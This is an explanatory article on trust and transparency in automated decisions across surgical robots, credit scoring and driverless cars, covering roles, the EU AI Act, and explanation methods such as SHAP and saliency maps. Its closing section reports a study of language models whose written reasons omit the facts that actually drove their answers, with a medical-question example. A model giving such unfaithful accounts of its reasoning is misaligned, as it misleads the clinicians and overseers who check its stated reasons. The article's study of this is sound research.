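# Trust and Transparency in AI-Driven Robots and Automated Decisions in Healthcare, Finance and Autonomous Vehicles

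## What the machines decide and who has to understand it

Trust and transparency in automated decision-making is a field of research, engineering and law concerned with machines whose decisions people must accept, supervise or contest, usually without being able to follow how the machine reached them. In healthcare, these machines include surgical robots and programs that suggest a diagnosis or treatment. In finance, they include models that score credit applicants and services that invest savings automatically. On the road, they range from driver assistance to driverless cars. Policymakers and companies often treat explanation and fairness as the conditions for public acceptance.

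### A cutting path, a phone contract and a hard brake

Smith, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vision-Guided Resection of Central Airway Obstruction*, built a robot that removes a tumour from the windpipe with an electrocautery tool, which cuts by burning tissue. A camera takes a picture with depth information, and a neural network draws boxes around the tumour and the windpipe. A human supervisor accepts the boxes or draws new ones. If the network's score for a box falls below 70%, the program prompts the supervisor to draw it. The program then fits a smooth surface to the windpipe and plans a cut one millimetre above it. A screen shows the planned path and a number that measures how far it departs from the path predicted before the previous cut. If the number passes a threshold, an error message appears, and the supervisor can order a new picture and a new plan. In five trials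 on models made of chicken tissue and pig windpipe, the robot removed more than 90% of the tumour each time and never pierced the windpipe wall. The paper is not entirely consistent about the supervisor's role. In one passage the robot waits for approval before every cut, but in another it proceeds by itself when the number is low.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer's credit standing was too low. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind it. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling appears in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A bank that turns down a borrower based on a model's score makes the same kind of judgement.

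In late 2021, owners of recent Teslas began to complain that their cars slowed sharply on fast roads with nothing ahead, a problem that became known as phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering 695,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator and carried on. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without acting against the manufacturer, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

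Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had a worse version of the problem. Its software sometimes wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists four collisions to which the company's vehicles contributed, three of them with injuries. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), the software overreacted when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk, one of the triggers that would have been hard to guess from inside the car.

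The word "robot" applies only loosely to many of these systems. Financial "robots" are software; a robo-adviser, for example, is a program that chooses and adjusts investments. Many medical systems only advise, and most surgical robots only assist. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two work under the surgeon's continuous control, four can carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and three can draw up a plan for the individual patient.

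*Surgery 4.0* (2026) describes two exceptions, machines that mill bone for an implant and lasers that reshape the eye, which run programmed sequences under a clinician's supervision. It puts bone milling at level 4 on its scale, whereas Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3 on theirs, so a level means little without its scale. Autonomous removal of soft tumours remains experimental. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass by itself.

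### Supervisor, affected person, passenger

A surgeon watching the robot's screen and a Tesla driver with a foot near the pedals are both supervisors because they can override the system. The phone customer is an affected person, someone the system makes decisions about. A rider in a driverless taxi is a passenger and has no control over the system. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) notes that Zoox's purpose-built taxis have no traditional manual controls.

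Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They named six roles people can have, including operators, who work the system; executors, who make the decision; decision-subjects; and examiners. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) use four roles in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. Neither scheme has a separate role for passengers. They could be classed as decision-subjects, but that would hide how their needs differ from those of other decision-subjects.

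A supervisor has to know right away whether to override. The Tesla driver has a second or two and the surgeon has a pause between cuts, so neither has time for a long explanation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a paper on robots in settings such as nuclear sites, warns that too much detail could delay an operator's decision at a critical moment. The discrepancy number on the surgical robot's screen suits this need fairly well because it signals that a path deserves a closer look without giving the reason for the path. Supervisors have to learn most of what they need to know beforehand. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) draw on aviation to propose minimum training for drivers of partly automated cars, and note that automation sometimes strained pilots' attention and often caused distractions itself.

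Speed hardly matters to someone affected by a decision that has already been made. They need to know whether and how to contest it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two easily confused aims. Someone refused a loan who seeks recourse accepts that they would not have repaid it, and wants to know what to change to qualify next time. Someone who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid, and wants grounds for reversing it. Advice to earn more is useful for recourse but almost useless for contesting the refusal.

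*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information on which they can base a demand that a decision be revoked. This information need not be an explanation. For example, the fact that the model was very unsure about an applicant may help the applicant's case. The paper also sets a lower standard for starting a review than for overturning the decision outright. A customer who finds a wrong address in their file may have enough to start a review but not enough to overturn the decision.

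Passengers decide whether to get into a driverless car before the journey starts. During the journey, an explanation of why the car is braking may calm them, but they cannot act on it, and there is no ruling to appeal afterwards. It would help them to know how often these cars crash, in what conditions, and compared with what. Dhar and colleagues recommend explaining single cases to operators and subjects, and a model's overall behaviour to developers and validators. This advice does not fit passengers well, because they are laypeople who need the overall picture.

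One person can hold several roles. When a doctor consults a diagnostic program, Tomsett and colleagues list both doctor and patient as executors. They call this debatable, since the doctor weighs the advice and answers for it but the patient ultimately chooses the treatment. The same patient is much closer to a passenger when under anaesthetic while a robot mills bone. Some people fit none of the three roles, such as the motorcyclists who ran into the back of braking Zoox cars. They had not chosen to ride in the cars, could not override them, and had received no decision they could contest.

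### Trust is an attitude, reliance is something people do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because someone who can check every output without effort or expense, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, does not need to trust the agent.

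Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean a belief, a willingness to act, or the act itself. Lee and See separated these with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs inform an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. In this framework, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Workload, self-confidence and time pressure can also affect whether people rely on a system, so researchers can't measure trust just by observing reliance.

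Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In Lee and See's example of trust without reliance, an operator trusts an automated controller and intends to use it, but does the job by hand because there is no time to switch it on. A rider whose driverless taxi has just braked violently on an empty street may have lost all confidence in the car, but keeps relying on it until it stops because it has no pedals or steering wheel. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the general point that a person with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway.

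Trustworthiness is how far a system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, treat trust and trustworthiness as wholly separate, because people can trust a model that is not trustworthy. A rise in trust is therefore not good in itself. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short.

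Trust has poor resolution when large differences in a system's ability produce only small differences in trust. It has functional specificity when a person trusts some functions and not others. A Tesla owner may be happy with the car's cruise control in general but keep a foot over the accelerator on a bright road striped with shadows. That owner's trust is fairly specific, and probably better calibrated than one overall rating out of ten could show.

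Similar terms describe behaviour. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is some paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and Raees and Papangelis stress that this requires the ability to tell the two apart. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without this ability, but will also follow the system when it is wrong.

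Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. A passenger in a self-driving taxi does this only by getting in. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence.

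Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley trace it most often to false alarms. False alarms can outnumber true ones partly because real hazards are rare. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real hazards and wrongly reacts to 1% of harmless situations, and one situation in a thousand is hazardous. In a thousand situations, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. Users may reasonably start ignoring the alarms when ten in eleven are false, even though an engineer could fairly call the system accurate.

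Abuse is a failing of designers and managers, who automate whatever they can without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. Those people's work becomes a by-product of the automation. A driver whose main remaining duty is to watch for a rare braking error arguably has this kind of job. The category is worth keeping because it stops people from blaming every accident on an inattentive user. Parasuraman and Riley also note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

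### Four things called transparency

Tomsett and colleagues use "transparency" only for information about a system's inner workings and training data, and "explainability" for the ability to clarify its outputs. Few others define transparency so strictly. In law and company policy, the term covers at least four different disclosures, and an organisation can provide one generously while refusing the rest.

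The most basic form of transparency is disclosing that a machine makes a decision or contributes to it. Even this disclosure is sometimes missing. Lee and colleagues found two surgical robots whose FDA documents reported machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following only hand-written rules. Three more were advertised on their product websites as using machine learning, although their FDA summaries did not mention it. A surgeon who read only those summaries would not have known that the robots used it. Lee and colleagues did not try to explain the difference between the websites and the summaries.

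Disclosing general performance and limits means publishing error rates, test results and the conditions in which a system does badly. Passengers need this most, and supervisors need it in advance. These disclosures are often sparse, and only 19 of the 49 surgical robots came with clinical testing data. They also do little for a person affected by a decision. If a credit model is right about 95 applicants in 100, a rejected applicant still can't tell from that figure whether the model was wrong about them.

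That applicant needs an explanation of one decision, and the Court of Justice was fairly specific about what the phone customer could demand. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate for the company to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is one of several ways to explain an output. Giving the person the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

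Opening records to inspectors makes them available to people with the expertise and legal power to use them. It can also ease the conflict between public disclosure and companies' interests. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may fear applicants will game a model they understand too well, and companies regularly claim trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making that claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

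Inspectors can also act for people who cannot ask for themselves, such as the motorcyclists behind the Zoox cars. After opening an inquiry in May 2024, NHTSA required Zoox to hand over data on hard braking by its software and analysed the events itself. The events were selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. Zoox gave its account of the needless braking in its recall filing in March 2025, four months after it had updated the software in every affected car.

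## Why explanation and fairness are treated as conditions of public trust

Advocates of explanation often argue that people who cannot inspect a system cannot judge it, and so have no good grounds for trusting it. People then refuse to use it, or resent it where they have no choice. Explanation is supposed to let them inspect it. Fairness matters for trust because discrimination is one of the faults people would want to look for, and a system that discriminates does not deserve their trust.

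The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives trust as the purpose of the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. To show why the law is needed, the Commission explains that if nobody can find out why a system turned someone down for a job or a public benefit, it is hard to tell whether the system disadvantaged that person unfairly.

Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, make the same case for robots. They want people to be able to inspect a robot's algorithms, learn its functions and limits, follow its decisions as it works, and know which ethical principles its designers built in. They argue that without this transparency, nobody can verify that a robot behaves ethically, and public trust erodes. They expect greater transparency to speed adoption by helping people understand and accept robots.

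Farooq and Iqbal's paper is a roadmap and reports no experiment of its own. It leaves the long-term effect of transparency on public trust to future research, although the case depends on that link. They also warn that simplified explanations can produce misplaced confidence, which a company that only wanted acceptance would have little reason to mind.

### Reasons owed to people regardless of trust

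A rejected loan applicant may be owed reasons whatever effect they have on trust. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right to explanation that is now in the AI Act. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that consumers who get no reasons can't tell whether a decision was fair, and so can't challenge one that was discriminatory or mistaken. The Austrian social affairs ministry's manual for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

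The ministry also tells companies that high legal and ethical standards can strengthen consumers' trust, so the two arguments are often made together. But an explanation can protect a customer's rights without increasing trust. If the Austrian phone operator had explained its refusal and the customer had discovered that it was based on somebody else's debts, the customer would probably have trusted the operator less. By the argument from rights, the explanation would still have succeeded, because the customer could then contest the decision. A reassuring but false explanation might have raised trust while leaving the customer without grounds to contest the decision.

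The argument from trust also makes explanations optional if something else raises trust more cheaply. A company that cared only about trust could rely on a familiar brand or a money-back guarantee instead, but it would still have to explain its decisions if it owed its customers reasons.

Equal treatment also matters apart from its effect on trust. A lender that charges one ethnic group more for the same risk wrongs that group's members even if nobody finds out and everyone trusts the lender. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, follows this reasoning. It calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest because this protects people from discrimination, without appealing to trust. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards when they cannot find or correct bias without it.

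A right to reasons has limits. Farooq and Iqbal say its scope should depend on how much the decision affects someone's life, how complex and urgent it is, whether an explanation would compromise privacy or security, and whether an understandable explanation is technically feasible. A bank that refuses a loan can usually meet these conditions. The argument from rights is strongest for people affected by a decision. Passengers and supervisors have no decision against them to contest, so the case for giving them explanations rests mostly on safety and trust.

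### The correlation between explanation and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A fixed-effect calculation, which assumes that every study estimates the same true correlation, gave 0.204. Random-effects calculations, which let the true correlation differ from study to study, gave 0.194 to 0.196. The second method suits these studies better because their results varied widely, with an I² (the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce) of 78%.

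A correlation of this size is real but weak. Squaring it shows that about 4% of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in the other. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 cases with above-average explainability would also have above-average trust, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

The high I² suggests that the average combines different situations, and that explanation may matter considerably in some and hardly at all in others. The correlation also doesn't show the direction of influence, since people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously. Atf and Lewis describe trust as growing out of secure, predictable performance that protects users' interests without manipulating them, which a system could provide without explaining anything.

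Even a strong effect on trust would not show whether explanations do any good. An explanation screen could raise loan officers' trust in an accurate credit model and a poor one by the same amount. A study that measured only trust would count both increases as successes, even though the officers would be no better at telling the models apart and more willing to follow the poor one. For their trust to be calibrated, their trust in the poor model would have needed to fall.

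### Trustworthiness and the institutions that vouch for it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related point about doctors, officials and other professionals in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who do not. On this view, more trust is a poor goal, because confidence tricksters also want it. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she judged trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability.

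O'Neill was also sceptical of transparency as a remedy. Publishing more information can end secrecy without ending deception, and it does little for people who cannot understand or check it. Applied to machines, her view implies that companies should provide evidence that an ordinary person can use. Test results can provide evidence of a system's competence and reliability, but honesty is a quality of the company that reports them.

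Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues observe in *Social Explainability of AI* that most people board planes without knowing the pilot or understanding how the plane works. They trust the system of rules and authorities that governs aviation. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that technical understanding may not be what makes AI seem transparent and trustworthy, and that people may gain more from learning who governs it.

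The comparison with aviation works well for passengers in driverless cars, because they mainly need evidence of overall safety. An independent body can test for that, and a manufacturer that must pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them. But someone still has to inspect the machine, so the regulator needs transparency instead of the passenger. The comparison works less well for a refused borrower, because certifying a credit model does not show whether it was right about that applicant.

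Institutions also have to earn trust, and the level of trust varies. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries about how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust, compared with 44% in the United States. A regulator's approval will reassure fewer people in places where trust in the regulator is low.

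Surveys of trust in AI itself cast doubt on the claim that people refuse to use what they distrust. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used AI regularly, so at least some people use AI without saying they would trust it. The other 54% included people who chose a neutral answer, so not all of them distrusted AI. The question was also about "AI systems" in general, which covers chatbots as well as medical software, so the result gives little idea of how someone would feel about a surgical robot.

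In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew asked roughly 5,000 US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The question measures concern rather than distrust, since a person can be confident that a system works and still worry about losing a job to it. Neither survey shows that explanations would change these attitudes.

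### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts both arguments into law, mainly through duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use as sensitive, as it does credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale.

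Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as banks and hospitals. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable conditions that could reduce that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which could help a bank notice unequal treatment. Information that helps to explain an output is required only "where applicable".

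None of this goes directly to the loan applicant or the patient. *Recital 72*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, justifies the duty on the grounds that some AI systems are opaque and complex and that deployers need help to meet their own obligations.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses.

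Awareness of automation bias may be a weak defence against it. A radiologist with a few seconds for each scan might know about the bias and still have no time to look for contrary evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

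Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably do this without describing the model's inner workings.

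The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A contributor to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects it to have limited practical effect because data-protection law already contains a similar right, which the phone customer relied on.

The three articles reach the sectors very unevenly:

| Sector | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 | In force since 2 August 2026, but depends on a high-risk category that applies only from 2 December 2027 |
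| Surgical robots and diagnostic software that are high-risk as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Does not apply, unless the use is also on the Annex III list |
| Cars | No direct duty; EU lawmakers must take the requirements into account in future vehicle rules | Does not apply |

The dates come from the 2026 amendment, whose full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Since the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is uncertain whether a refused borrower can use it before December 2027.

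Some lenders may avoid the new duties for longer still. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps its present credit model largely unchanged could stay outside the regime. Public authorities are an exception and must make such systems comply by August 2030. Having an employee sign off each refusal would not exempt a bank. *AI Act*, a law firm's summary (Kowalski, 2026), reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether an Annex III use counts as high-risk. Robo-advisers are in a different position because Annex III does not list investment advice.

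Reed Smith confirms in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that the amendment left medical devices within the high-risk regime. But the Commission may limit duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those limits by August 2027. Patients have no right to an explanation under Article 86 when a surgical robot or diagnostic program is high-risk only as a medical device. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so a patient whom a hospital gives lower priority on a program's advice may have a stronger claim to an explanation than one whom a robot operates on.

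Vehicle safety law falls under a part of Annex I that the Act mostly leaves to other legislation. Annex III covers safety components used to manage road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. Drivers, passengers and pedestrians therefore have no right under Article 86 to learn why a car braked.

Since 2 August 2026, providers in all three sectors have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. For example, a bank's chatbot has to identify itself as AI, even though the bank's credit model does not yet have to meet the stricter requirements of Article 13.

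The Act relies on technical standards to spell out what compliance involves, and much of that detail is still missing. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The delay was one reason for postponing the duties.

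IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, grades autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. On the users' scale, written information about the system earns a low grade. Level 3 requires the system to explain why it just did something when a user asks, and level 4 requires it to answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The investigators' scale concerns records of what happened before an accident. A driverless taxi could therefore score high on the investigators' scale but low on the scale for users, including its passengers.

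## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the system

A driverless taxi that reached level 3 on IEEE 7001's scale for users would have to show a passenger why it had just braked. A program that displays a plausible reason is easy to build, but displaying the actual reason is harder, and the passenger has almost no way to check which one is on the screen.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) separates local explanations, which support a single recommendation, from global ones, which describe how a model works overall. Explanations also differ in how they are produced. Some developers build a model whose calculation people can read directly. More often, a second program produces a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a finished model.

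### Sharing out the credit for a loan score

Feature attribution starts with a model, one case and the score the model gave it, and divides the credit for that score among the inputs. The user usually sees a bar chart. The best-known version, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. With n inputs, the share of input i is

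φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are known. The last bracket is the change in score from adding input i to the set. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over every order in which the inputs could be added. Most credit models cannot run with blank fields, so the software fills unknown fields with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores.

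Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends if the estimate is 0.70 or higher. An applicant earns €40,000 a year and owes €12,000. Without either fact, the estimate is 0.30, the average for all applicants. It is 0.50 with income only, 0.20 with debt only and 0.60 with both, so the bank refuses the loan.

Income raises the score by 0.20 when it comes first and by 0.40 when it comes after debt, so its share is the average, 0.30. Debt lowers the score by 0.10 when it comes first and raises it by 0.10 when it comes after income, so its share is zero. The shares add up to 0.30, the gap between this applicant's score and the average score.

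The debt changed the score in both comparisons, but the two effects cancel out, so the chart would show a long bar for income and nothing for debt. The applicant could reasonably conclude that the debt played no part. When income is unknown, a €12,000 debt is a bad sign, perhaps because most applicants earn little and could not manage it. For someone earning €40,000, it is a fairly good sign, perhaps because it is smaller than many of the debts the software averages over.

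A model that ignored debt could produce the same chart. If its four scores were 0.30, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.60, income would again get 0.30 and debt zero. A debt adviser would want to know which of these models the bank uses, but couldn't tell from the attribution. Some tools report the joint effects of pairs of inputs separately, which would show the difference, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to check.

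Twenty inputs also form more than a million sets, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of sets or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. LIME, another popular method, instead makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It then plots the formula's weights as bars.

A bar chart can correctly show how much a model uses each input and still mislead people about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan model in which age gets a large share even though it does not predict default. The model uses age only to remove age-related variation from other inputs that do predict default. Statisticians call an input used this way a suppressor variable. The chart is right that the model uses age, but a loan officer would be wrong to take it as evidence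 that older or younger borrowers are more likely to default.

### The smallest change that would reverse the refusal

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search. The program looks for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but whom the bank would accept:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.70

Here f is the model and d measures distance. A euro of income and a year of age are not comparable, so designers usually scale each change by how much that input varies among applicants. They can also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

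Suppose the search finds that an applicant's score would reach 0.70 if either income rose to €46,000 or debt fell to €6,000. The designer's choice of d determines which change counts as closer. The bank might then tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been €6,000.

This advice concerns the input that had no bar in the chart. The two explanations are consistent because Shapley shares compare the applicant with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with the bank's threshold. But an applicant who saw only the chart would have had no reason to pay off any debt.

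Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the new figures. It is therefore true of the model for those figures, but it reveals little about how the model treats others. If the applicant's income fell slightly while they were paying off the debt, €6,000 might no longer be low enough. The bank might also have replaced the model by then.

### Heat maps and similar cases

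A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. The program calculates how much the network's score for one label, such as "tumour", would change if each pixel changed slightly, then shows the user the picture with the most influential areas coloured in. Grad-CAM, a common variant, does the calculation at a late stage of the network, which produces coarser patches that are easier to read.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. If it does, the map should change when that learning is destroyed. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. Maps from plain pixel calculations and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method people liked for its crisp outlines, hardly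 changed, because the method worked much like an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects whatever the network has learned.

Some of the methods passed, so Afroogh and colleagues go too far in treating this result as evidence that post-hoc methods in general are unfaithful. But passing does not show that a method is faithful, because a map can change when the network's weights are randomized and still misrepresent the trained network.

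Even a faithful saliency map may show where a network found its evidence without showing what the evidence was. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "husky" and one for "flute", and they looked almost identical. Afroogh and colleagues make a similar point about mammograms. A good map highlights the lesion that the radiologist has already found, but the radiologist wants help deciding whether to biopsy it.

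Another method shows the user past cases with known outcomes, chosen because their internal representations in the model are closest to that of the present case. A doctor might see five earlier scans with their diagnoses. Some models take their output directly from the nearest past cases, so this explanation is faithful for them. If a separate program picks the cases to accompany a neural network's output, they show only which cases the network represents similarly, and the output may have depended on something else.

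### A robot's account of its plan or its failure

A conventional robot planner works through explicit steps, so a program can build an explanation from the planner's records. People usually want to know why the robot did one thing instead of another. Suppose a hospital delivery robot takes the long corridor and a nurse asks why it didn't take the short one. The program adds the requirement to use the short corridor, plans again and compares the two plans. If the new plan takes three minutes longer because of a locked door, the program gives that delay and its cause as the explanation.

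To explain a failure, the program checks the conditions that must hold before each action and the results that should follow it. When the gripper closes on nothing, the program looks for the first sensor reading that did not match what the plan required. It might report that the camera did not detect the tray's handle. But if the camera mistook a shadow for the handle, the records will show no problem until the gripper closed, and the report will miss the cause.

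*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) applies this idea to cars. A rule-based planner produces a path, along with a trace of the constraints, candidate paths and safety checks it used to choose that path. A program turns the trace into sentences, and a neural network learns to produce both the sentences and the path. The sentences accurately describe how the planner chose the path, but they may not describe how the network does, since it could learn to imitate the sentences and the path without using one to produce the other.

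### Five properties of a good explanation

An explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another, so it helps to test several properties separately.

| Property | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It reports what actually produced the output | Change something the explanation presents as important and measure whether the output changes |
| Stability | Nearly identical cases get nearly identical explanations | Repeat the calculation, or change the input by a negligible amount |
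| Completeness | It covers enough of what influenced the output | Measure how much of the model's behaviour someone can reconstruct from it |
| Comprehensibility | The intended reader understands it | Ask readers to put it in their own words or answer questions about it |
| Usefulness for a task | People do the task better with it | Compare their performance with and without it, including when the system is wrong |

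Definitions of completeness vary. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish from faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues use the term for the amount of detail. The loan example supports distinguishing completeness from faithfulness, because the bar chart was correctly calculated and easy to read but left out an effect the applicant needed to know about.

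Stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is faithful. The Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed even when the network's weights were randomized. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly when the model's decision does, for example when one extra euro of debt turns an approval into a refusal.

Faithfulness tests have their own weaknesses. Deleting an input can produce a case unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a program that chose protocols for brain scans. Removing the words that an attribution method had highlighted sharply reduced the program's performance, so the method passed the test. But expert reviewers found that the highlights often missed the decisive clinical terms. The test could not show whether the program relied on the wrong words or the method had missed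 the right ones.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can write its reasons before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a justification. Either way, it generates them like any other text, and they are not guaranteed to match what determined the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the facts that models mention in their explanations with the facts that change their answers. They removed one fact at a time from a question, collected 50 responses to each version and measured how much the answers changed. Faithful explanations mention influential facts often and other facts rarely. The faithfulness score is therefore the correlation between a fact's influence and how often explanations mention it, with a maximum of 1. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30.

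One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Of all the facts tested, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects. These are old models, and 30 questions are too few to rank them, since Claude's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. The example still shows how a doctor could check every stated reason, find each one medically sensible and learn little about what had influenced the answer.

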